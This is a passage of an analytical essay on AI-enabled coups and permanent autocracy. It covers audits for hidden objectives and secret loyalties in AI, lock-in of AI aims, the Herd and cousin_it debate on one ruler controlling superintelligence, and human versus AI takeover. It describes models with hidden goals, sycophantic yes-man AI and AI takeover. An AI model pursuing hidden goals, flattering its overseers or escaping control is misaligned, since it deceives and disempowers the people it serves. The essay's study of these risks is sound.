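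They also recommend that several people review the code used to train a model, that different teams control different stages of the work, and that outside auditors search for hidden goals. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The access a company allows is therefore likely to limit what auditors can find.

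By 2026, an outside auditor could examine an AI company's private data and publicly disagree with the company, as METR did with Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

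However, Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others speed up. The reviews also dealt with the speed of research and its risks, and did not look for a secret loyalty to an executive.

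Exclusive access is harder to prevent, because some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing general planning and strategy tools with the public if possible. They would restrict the most dangerous capabilities, but make sure many employees, auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties know about them. They also advise governments not to merge all AI development into one national project unless other risks require it.

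Existing laws cover only part of this risk. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and to give the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers. But it defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it might not cover a bloodless coup. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems most likely to be used in a coup.

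Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. They reply that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that removing a safeguard would alert others who stand to lose. The second reply is weaker if the leader moves in small steps, as in Svolik's account of how dictators become too powerful for their allies to restrain.

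### Whether AI would help defenders as much

AI could also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people have. Soldiers may obey such orders because they fear for their families or want a promotion. An AI system trained and tested to refuse them would have neither reason to obey, and every copy could refuse at once. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent officials when someone asks for help with a coup. AI could read all the records of how a company uses its models, which would take human auditors far too long. Governments could use the AI systems that are best at hacking to find and fix weaknesses in military equipment before an attacker exploited them.

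Because of these advantages, more capable AI won't necessarily favour a usurper. But the advantages depend on who can change the system. Honecker could not have retrained 8,000 police officers and soldiers overnight, but someone with enough control over an AI system might be able to replace the rules in every copy with one update. This is why Davidson and colleagues want security measures that restrain even the most senior executives.

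Defenders would also need AI of roughly the same quality. If several companies have similarly capable models, auditors can use one company's model to examine another's, and a government can compare the models' advice. If one project is far ahead, its systems may be able to hide things that no outside system can find. Defence therefore depends heavily on how large the lead becomes and on how many people inside the leading project can see what its systems are doing.

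## Whether an autocracy could become permanent

If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a regime might last much longer than 14 years, the median for autocracies since 1946. Some researchers worry about stable totalitarianism, a regime that controls most of life and lasts for centuries or longer. They usually imagine it as global. Lock-in is a broader term for any situation in which a set of rulers or values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

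### Why totalitarian states ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of permanent autocracy in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that totalitarian regimes differ from ordinary dictatorships because they try to remake human behaviour, which takes terror on a huge scale. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and he asked whether that was luck.

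Caplan thinks it mostly was. Only military defeat ended Nazi Germany, and Hitler's generals had generally favoured a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan argues that their regimes softened because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth, not because the systems had proved unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

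Caplan attributes this loss of will mainly to the existence of freer and richer countries. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and some lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact with foreigners, but then it can't borrow their ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

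The evidence for this theory is thin, as Caplan partly admits. He counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. The two isolated states he mentions also had different outcomes. Albania gave up one-party rule in 1990, five years after its dictator Enver Hoxha died, while North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without liberalising much.

He expects better surveillance to do little to prolong a regime, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic screening might one day keep such people out of power, and drugs that slow ageing might let the same leader rule for longer.

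He worries more about world government than about any of these technologies. He thinks it could grow peacefully out of unions like the European Union, or out of fear of environmental disaster and terrorism, and later become totalitarian. On this view, efforts to protect humanity from other catastrophes could help cause totalitarianism.

### How AI could keep a regime's aims fixed

*The Totalitarian Threat* argues that succession is dangerous for a regime because each new leader may want something different. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could remove the need for a human successor. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It claims that AGI would make extremely long lock-in feasible, but says much less about how likely that is. Such lock-in could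 preserve a tyranny, a religion or a system of democratic elections.

Founders have always been able to leave written instructions, but nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that arose after they died. An AI that had spent years learning a founder's views could give an answer, and it would not age. Computers do sometimes corrupt stored data, but comparing several copies corrects most errors. Suppose each copy of a single 0 or 1 has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, an error survives only if at least two flip:

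3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents would also ensure that some survive any local disaster. But this protection depends on the copies failing independently, and it can't correct a mistake in the original.

An AI with an intact record of its aims might still stop following them, because it has to keep learning about a changing world and what it learns could alter its aims. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting AI systems to versions that have passed thorough tests. For an unfamiliar decision, the regime could start up several copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the regime could ban that argument, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. Finnveden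 and colleagues are less sure of this part of their case, because they can't identify and rule out everything that might change an AI's aims.

The regime would also have to stop everyone else from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost

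8 billion × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion a year,

or about seven times the world's total output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the bill down to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could manage with far less surveillance. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

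Their argument depends on two demanding conditions. Someone must first learn how to make AI reliably pursue chosen aims, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be easier for a dominant regime than for a company in a race, since the regime could use slow, expensive methods and forbid competing AI. The regime must also start with uncontested military and economic power, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. If both conditions are met, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since it could accept complete stagnation. But their argument assumes a level of dominance that no past regime has achieved.

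### How low the yearly risk would have to be

A regime's hazard rate, or yearly risk of falling, shows how far it is from being permanent. Suppose the rate is 10%, made up of 5 percentage points from insiders, 2 from uprisings, 2 from succession struggles and 1 from foreign defeat. The table shows the effect of removing these causes one at a time.

| Causes that remain | Yearly hazard | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
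|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 10% | 10 years | Practically zero |
| Uprisings, succession, foreign defeat | 5% | 20 years | Practically zero |
| Succession, foreign defeat | 3% | 33 years | Practically zero |
| Foreign defeat | 1% | 100 years | About 1 in 23,000 |

Removing nine-tenths of the danger makes the regime last ten times as long on average, but a thousand years is still almost out of reach. For an even chance of lasting that long, the hazard *h* has to satisfy

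(1 − *h*)^1000 = 0.5, which gives *h* ≈ 0.07%.

The 1% annual risk of foreign defeat is about 14 times too high for a regime to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, so failing to deal with a single threat is enough to keep the regime from being permanent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a total risk from all causes of about one in 1.4 million a year.

However, the hazard need not stay constant. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime that starts out stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to become more secure. If its hazard began at 1% and halved every 50 years, the later risks would add so little that the regime would have about a 48% chance of never falling.

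A single best guess for the hazard is also misleading when nobody knows what the hazard would be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a future regime's annual hazard is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. The average, about 0.9%, would give the regime only about 1 chance in 8,500 of lasting a thousand years. But the true chance is about 9%, nearly all of it from the case in which the regime has dealt with every cause. The short lives of past regimes are therefore weak evidence against permanence if AI has even a modest chance of removing all the causes together.

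### The causes that AI might not remove

Rivals abroad would be the hardest cause to remove without conquering the world. Nick Bostrom, one of the editors of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might lead to world government without democratic consent, because the country that made it could subjugate everyone else. Caplan objected in 2008 that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly long enough. Nobody then had evidence on how quickly companies copy each other's AI, and the catching up since mostly supports him. But companies might stop catching up if AI takes over its own development. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing.

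A regime without such an advantage would face armed rivals. Even if its chance of losing a war were only 0.1% a year, it would have a 63% chance of losing one within a thousand years. Nuclear weapons might lower the yearly risk of invasion further, but would also make any war more destructive.

Splits among the rulers could bring down even a regime that faced no threat from its people. Svolik attributes such splits partly to the lack of a court that could enforce bargains between a dictator and his allies, and AI might be able to enforce them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could agree on a compromise, build AI systems to pursue it and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The members of a junta could do the same. But they would have to trust whoever built and tested the systems, and anyone who could still alter the systems would be a target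 for bribery or assassination.

Faults in the AI are a different kind of danger because they could affect the whole regime at once. Copies of an AI with the same flaw would all fail in the same way, without having to find each other and plot as people planning a coup do. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about controlling outsiders is cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a more divided one. Keeping several different AI systems would reduce this danger, but they might disagree.

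The ruler could also change his mind, and would have far longer to do so if he lived for centuries. He could prevent this from changing his policies only by giving the AI aims that he could no longer revise. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to do this. If he keeps the power to revise the AI's aims, his rule could be permanent even if the way he treats people changes completely, for better or worse.

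Extending a ruler's life might seem the simplest way to make an autocracy permanent, and several rulers have tried it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by Stephen Clare, mentions Chinese emperors who took immortality elixirs, some of which were probably poisonous. It also describes research funded by Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

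That may be true of those two, but the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose analysis Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, because most fall for other reasons first. Ageing would matter much more once a regime had removed those other threats. A ruler who faced a 1.5% yearly risk of natural death and only a 0.1% yearly risk of losing power for any other reason could expect to rule for about 62 years, or 1,000 years without the risk of natural death.

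### How likely stable totalitarianism is

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never decreases in that time, and rose to 25% if it falls to one. So nearly all of his 5% comes from political unification. He must also have given unification at most a 20% chance, since a higher chance would push the total above 5%.

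Clare considered roughly the next century and multiplied three guesses:

25% (technology makes entrenchment possible) × 25% (someone tries it) × 5% (they succeed) ≈ 0.3%.

That is about 1 in 330. People have also quoted his estimate as 1 in 30,000, about ninety times lower than the figure in his article.

These estimates are closer than they look. If spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5% would be about 0.5% per century, compared with Clare's 0.3%. Caplan required his world government to last only a thousand years, but an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article called the risk "much lower" than 5% on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual.

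Caplan's and Clare's similar estimates don't strongly confirm each other, because the two have different routes in mind. Caplan was sceptical that AI could bring about world domination, while Clare expects most plausible routes to involve advanced AI. Someone who believed in both routes would have reason to give a higher estimate than either of them.

Clare acknowledges that his result is also very sensitive to his guesses. Raising them to 50%, 50% and 20% gives 5%, and lowering them to 10%, 10% and 1% gives 0.01%. His 25% chance that anyone tries looks low if many leaders will have access to the technology. If twenty leaders had access and each independently had a 5% chance of trying, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would try. The 5% chance of success is harder to judge because it depends on whether one group can get far enough ahead of its rivals. Clare set it low partly because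 he expects the rest of the world to resist.

David Althaus, who co-wrote the paper on malevolent actors, doubts that resistance would be so united, because autocracies often cooperate with each other. He also thinks permanent rule over part of humanity is considerably more likely than permanent rule over all of it. Autocracies produce perhaps 20% to 25% of the world's output, and simple extrapolation would give a coalition of them a similar share of humanity's future. He suggests the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of that future, and cause suffering on an enormous scale, may be more than 1%.

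Clare partly agrees. In one of his scenarios, the government of a large country uses AI to entrench itself without conquering anyone. He thinks taking over a great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a government could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it first. But his 5% estimate for the chance of success includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals, so it may understate this danger.

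Althaus's extrapolation assumes that today's autocracies will neither reform nor fall, but most past autocracies did one or the other. A regime that ruled only part of the world would be easier to establish than a world government but harder to make permanent, because it would still have foreign enemies and its officials could see how people lived elsewhere.

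## Whether the historical record applies to a ruler with advanced AI

No past ruler has been secure from removal for centuries, so the record of emperors and dictators may be a poor guide to how a ruler with that security would behave. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated how far the record applies. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them in response to each other, and then published both statements. They assumed that someone has built a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and that it obeys whoever controls it.

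Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed humane values instead of one person's orders. They disagree about what to hope for if neither happens. cousin_it wants many people to have powerful AI of their own, because a few people who controlled all of it would probably treat everyone else badly. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that a single secure ruler would be less dangerous. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

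### Herd's argument

Herd thinks past rulers did most of their harm because they were afraid, wanted scarce things or didn't know what was going on. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured. Leopold II wanted rubber, and Russian landowners demanded the most from their serfs when they faced ruin. Under Khrushchev, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in the following years.

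Nobody could overthrow a ruler who had an obedient superintelligence and no rivals. Machines could produce more than people needed, and his AI could tell him the truth whenever he asked.

Herd also believes that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm. Making everyone rich would cost a ruler with advanced AI almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough for the ruler to do it. Herd also expects the ruler to improve over time, because people behave better when they feel safe, and the ruler would have centuries to listen to critics and think about what he wanted.

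Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. The very bad outcomes mainly involve an extremely sadistic or callous person taking control. He calls all of this uncertain and admits that everything he knows about Russian serfdom came from asking AI models.

### How much past harm came from fear, scarcity and ignorance

Herd claims that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. That can't be right if malice includes all deliberate killing. Mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900, so famines caused by bad management would need to have killed at least a billion. The claim is more plausible if malice means only cruelty for its own sake, but that definition leaves out people who killed for a doctrine or to destroy a rival.

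Scarcity explains the terror in the Congo well, since a machine that made rubber would have removed the reason for it. cousin_it instead takes the contrast between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo as evidence that abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects. The case can't separate the two explanations, because Leopold had both more power over the Congolese than over the Belgians and more to gain by hurting them. cousin_it's other example, the early United States' treatment of Native Americans, has the same problem, because the settlers wanted Native Americans' land even though they didn't need their labour.

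Killings that left the killers worse off are better evidence against Herd. Nazi Germany was short of workers and trains during the war, yet it used trains to take Jews to their deaths, including people who could have worked. Having plenty of workers and trains would only have made the killings easier.

Fear of rivals would fade once a ruler had won. But if Van der Maat is right that some rulers kill to complete their power, the danger would be greatest during the takeover. Herd accepts that the transition could be rough and is mostly concerned with what follows. It would help to know whether past monarchs at little risk of losing the throne were kinder than the rest, but the research on royal succession in Europe counted how often rivals deposed kings and did not measure how the kings treated people.

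An honest adviser can reduce a ruler's ignorance only if the ruler is willing to listen. Mao, for example, dismissed the minister who criticised the Great Leap Forward.

### Whether plenty would make a ruler generous

One reader summed up Herd's essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that everyone faces temptations, and that bad people are those who will hurt others for a small gain. A landowner who ruins a hundred families for slightly more income, on this view, shows how little he cares about them. Herd replied that a ruler would only have to care about people a little, because the ruler he imagines would have nothing to gain by hurting them.

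How far a little goodwill goes depends on the ruler's appetites. Suppose he cares about other people's welfare one-hundredth as much as his own. If extra wealth matters less to him the more he has, a standard way to write what he is trying to maximise is

ln(his share) + 0.01 × ln(everyone else's share).

He then does best by giving away about 1% of what he controls. If AI had made the world a million times richer, that 1% would be ten thousand times today's world income. But he might have a project that could absorb any amount, such as filling distant galaxies with copies of himself. If each unit he spends on it matters as much to him as the one before, he maximises

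his share + 0.01 × everyone else's share,

and he gives away nothing, because every unit is worth a hundred times more to him in his own hands.

A generous ruler might also not be generous to us. cousin_it points out that someone with that much power could create new beings he liked better, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

A well-meaning ruler who followed a doctrine could also do harm. cousin_it's examples are a ruler who puts gay people through conversion therapy and one who tries to create a new kind of human being, as Soviet leaders did. Herd expects a basically decent person to allow free speech and see that controlling people's thoughts is wrong, but many sincere believers in history did not see this. Joseph II also meant well, but the threat of revolt made him back down in Hungary, whereas a ruler with advanced AI would never have to give way.

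### Whether security and honest advice improve people

Herd's claim that secure power improves people has the least evidence behind it. The laboratory experiments on power gave mixed results and tested only brief, limited power.

Critics of Herd's argument reply that comfort often makes people complacent. People tend to rethink their values when something goes wrong in their lives, and a ruler who could fix or avoid any discomfort might never have a reason to. One critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces anything difficult. The child would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't clear that an adult would do much better.

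Herd relies on the ruler having a very long time to reflect. But time only helps if he can't close off the possibility of improving. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of asking his AI to make him wiser, and a 1% chance of asking for some change that ends his interest in wisdom, such as permanent bliss. Whichever request comes first settles the matter, so the chance that he ends up wiser is about

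2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 67%,

and it stays at 67% even if he lives for a million years.

The people under the ruler would also have to live through the time he spent reflecting. Stefan Torges of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, writes that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming" in his introduction to an essay on how long such reflection would last.

The AI may also give the ruler poor advice. cousin_it thinks rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. He cites the US government's demand in 2026 that Anthropic's AI not restrict how it could be used. A flattering AI could let the ruler withdraw into a private world where other people seem less and less real.

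Herd replies that a superintelligence wouldn't flatter by accident, since planning well requires telling truth from fiction. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and he would remember asking. But Herd concedes in a footnote that rulers tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this "will also lead them to tell their ASI explicitly to be sycophantic". Remembering this might not trouble the ruler much, since plenty of people keep friends who they know flatter them.

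Even an honest AI would influence the ruler through what it chose to bring up. One AI might point out contradictions in his values and suggest he resolve them, while another might truthfully tell him he would be happier if he took up a religion. His later values would then depend partly on who had trained the AI.

### Which restraints disappear as well

Herd's argument is mostly about rulers' reasons to do harm. Rulers have also had reasons to avoid it, and a secure ruler with advanced AI would lose many of those too.

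| What has shaped rulers' behaviour | With security, plenty and advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Wanting people's labour, land and goods | Mostly gone, unless the ruler's wants have no limit |
| Fear of rivals | Gone once he has won |
| Mistakes caused by false reports | Fewer, if he wants the truth |
| Cruelty and fanatical belief | Unchanged |
| Struggles for power that favour ruthless people | Depends on how he got there |
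| Need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers | Gone |
| Risk that someone will remove him | Gone |
| Death, and perhaps a milder successor | Possibly gone |

Herd accepts that past rulers treated people better when they needed people's loyalty, and says that a ruler with superintelligence would act purely on his own preferences. cousin_it could agree with that, but they disagree about what those preferences would be. The historical record is little help in settling this, because selfish rulers who needed their subjects often behaved much like kind ones.

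An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20 out of 100 past rulers gravely harmed their people. An optimist thinks 16 of the 20 did so through theft, fear or error, and would do no harm if they were rich, safe and well informed. A pessimist thinks this is true of only eight. That leaves four harmful rulers out of 100 for the optimist and 12 for the pessimist. Both then adjust their figures for the restraints that AI would remove and for the kind of person who would use it to take power.

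| Rulers out of 100 who gravely harm people | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| In the past | 20 | 20 |
| No longer driven to harm by theft, fear or error | −16 | −8 |
| Behaved well only because they needed people or feared removal | +1 | +30 |
| Extra cruel or fanatical people who would seize power with AI | +1 | +8 |
| With advanced AI | 6 | 50 |

The optimist and the pessimist accept the same history but estimate 6% and 50%. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about how many rulers behaved well only because they had to. The historical rate of harmful rule matters much less. If only 10 past rulers had harmed their people, and each side excused the same proportion of them as before, the estimates would be 4% and 44%. Better counts of past tyrants would therefore do little to settle the argument. Evidence about how rulers treated people they neither needed nor feared would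 help more.

The percentages also don't measure how long the harm would last or how many people it would affect. Even the worst dictators of the past never ruled most of humanity. If one person ruled the world permanently, everyone's future would depend on whether that person was benevolent or malevolent.

### How many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between about 10,000 and a million people would have to share power for the future to go as well as possible, if those people differ from each other as much as people picked at random from everyone alive.

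In its simplest model, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who want to use most of their wealth to do the most good and are right about what that is. A few are "rivals", who want vast resources for something incompatible with that. Almost everyone else is an "easygoer", who wants a pleasant life nearby and doesn't care what happens in distant galaxies. The bodhisattvas and rivals can therefore buy those galaxies cheaply, and the share of the possible value that humanity achieves is

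bodhisattvas ÷ (bodhisattvas + rivals).

If there are no bodhisattvas, the value is close to zero. A variant adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The table shows the average result if bodhisattvas and rivals are each one person in 10,000, first without destroyers and then with one per million people.

| Powerholders | Value without destroyers | Value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
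| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Adding people to a group at first raises the chance that it includes a bodhisattva. Once it probably has one, adding more people mainly raises the risk of including a destroyer.

Forethought guesses that between one in four and one in a million people are bodhisattvas, and that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million are destroyers. It thinks one person is fairly unlikely to be able to destroy so much, so it gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of including more people.

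Large groups can also pay for things that each member cares about only slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on it as much as a tenth of a cent spent on himself. Nobody would pay for it alone. But if 2,000 people agree to give a dollar each, the $2,000 spent is worth two dollars to each of them. With fewer than 1,000 people, the deal wouldn't be worth making.

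Forethought also expects powerholders to reflect better when they have equals who can contradict them. Most of that benefit would come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Adding members of the same clique would help much less, because they would mostly share the same views. People who seized power together, such as colleagues at one AI company, would probably be such a clique. The model also leaves out the unfairness of a coup and the sort of people who would attempt one, both of which favour sharing power more widely. Forethought therefore thinks that the best number of powerholders is probably higher than its range, and that preventing coups by small groups is especially important.

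Herd and Forethought measure different things, so this contradicts Herd less directly than it seems to. If an easygoer ruled alone, he might give everyone on Earth a wonderful life. Herd would count that as a good outcome, but it scores almost nothing in Forethought's model because the rest of the universe would go unused. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* builds on the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. Someone who cares mainly about whether the people alive today will be safe and free can reject that standard and give the table much less weight, but the case for having equals who can contradict a ruler would still stand.

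### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

One argument for tolerating a human ruler is that the AI might otherwise take power. Davidson (2025) compared the two outcomes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leaned towards thinking that AI would be the less bad ruler, though he called the piece a rough note and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

Davidson found the chatbots of the time kinder and more honest than most people. Evolution and ordinary life often reward humans for selfishness, whereas developers can try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely. But the right comparison is between a person and an AI that have each seized power. The AI's takeover would mean its training had failed in at least one important way, and perhaps in others, while the person's would suggest dark traits. Humans are also more likely than AIs to want revenge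 or enjoy cruelty. Like Herd, he thinks a human ruler might behave better once secure and rich.

His case depends heavily on how developers train future AI. If they train it mostly on automatically scored tasks, they may reward it more for getting results than for being kind. Such an AI might waste much of the future on things people don't value, even if it meant no harm.

In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader also objected that an AI that had escaped human control could have goals so strange that it drove humanity extinct, which almost no human wants to do. Someone replied that no human has ever been able to do without everyone else. Hitler needed allies and workers, and if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader answered that beyond food, most of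 what people want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. That gives a ruler a reason to keep some people alive, but not to treat them well. Unlike extinction, their survival would leave a chance that things improve later.

In a discussion of Davidson and colleagues' paper on AI-enabled coups, one commenter argued for human takeover by comparing expected losses. If rule by a small group would destroy 10% of the future's value and AI takeover would destroy all of it, the commenter reasoned, a human coup is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

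But this assumes that coups are as likely to succeed when AI is dangerous as when it is safe. A person can take over using AI only if the AI does what he says, and AI that obeys is less likely to take over by itself. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out obedient or disobedient, and the chance of AI takeover is 2% if it is obedient and 38% if it isn't, which makes 20% overall. Coups would succeed mostly in the obedient case, where they would replace an expected loss of 2% with a loss of 10%.

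Davidson and colleagues point out that many of the same safeguards work against both dangers, so it may also be unnecessary to choose between them. For example, auditors who look for signs that someone has made an AI secretly loyal to him might also find that the AI has hidden goals of its own.

### Whether sharing AI widely is more dangerous

Herd's strongest reason for accepting concentrated power is that he fears the alternative, in which millions of people have AI that can design new weapons or build still more powerful AI. The most vicious of them might strike first and win.

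The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Some people would have used one, and no government could have watched everybody. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes far better at preventing such acts. He thought prevention might require extremely thorough surveillance and much stronger world government, and acknowledged that both would be dangerous.

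The risk rises quickly with the number of people who have access. If each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using such a weapon, and N people have it, then

chance that someone uses it in a given year = 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^N.

For 100 people, that is 0.001%. For a million it is about 9.5%, and for 100 million it is almost certain.

cousin_it replies that everyone else's technology improves too. Another person's AI might find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and a police drone could shoot down an assassin's. The biggest weapons would be the easiest for a powerful state to detect. So the power needed to threaten the whole world would keep rising, and small groups would never catch up with it. Ordinary people would still gain some ability to look after themselves and resist oppression.

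This may well be true of most weapons, but Herd points out that it has to be true of all of them. If there are 20 possible kinds of catastrophic weapon, and each independently has a 95% chance of allowing a good defence, the chance that all of them do is only

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

The difficulty is real, although the number 20 is invented. Even a defence that works can come too late, because a cure takes time to make and distribute.

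However, preventing every attack might require a body that monitors all the world's computers and laboratories, and that body could then oppress everyone else. Caplan feared that efforts to prevent other disasters would lead to totalitarianism in this way. Even people who trust the monitors at first would need a way to restrain them if they changed. Herd suggests that encryption, and AI systems whose behaviour outsiders could verify, might let many parties share the monitoring so that none could abuse it, but nobody has built such a system on a global scale.

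People can use an AI without controlling it, though the debate treats the two as going together. AI companies already let millions of people use powerful models while blocking some dangerous requests. Many people could use a superintelligence in the same way, under limits that no single person could change. They would get much of the benefit that cousin_it wants without being able to build the weapons Herd fears. The hard part would be stopping the company, the government or a thief from removing the limits for themselves.

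### Who should control advanced AI

If Herd is right, only a small number of people should control the first AI capable of taking over, and choosing them well matters more than almost anything else. He prefers a small cooperative group to one person, because a group makes it less likely that someone exceptionally bad has full control, and he would like a democratic process to direct the group. He thinks the US president is the most likely person to end up in charge, so he believes the 2028 election deserves a lot of effort. He doesn't object to sharing weaker AI widely, and would restrict access only when the technology could threaten humanity's survival.

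cousin_it's view implies that governments and companies should not keep powerful AI to themselves even in the name of safety. Forethought's model points to something in between, with at least thousands of powerholders who differ from each other. An elected assembly of a few hundred members would fall well short of that, unless its members had to answer to a much larger public.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that none of this will happen on its own, even if a democracy builds the first superintelligence and the machine does exactly what it is told. In its example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds one, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. Whoever controls the machine can defeat any opposition, so elections and courts could no longer stop him. If that is right, people who want control to be widely shared would have to build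 that into the system before it becomes so powerful, while its developers still need other people's money, chips and permission.
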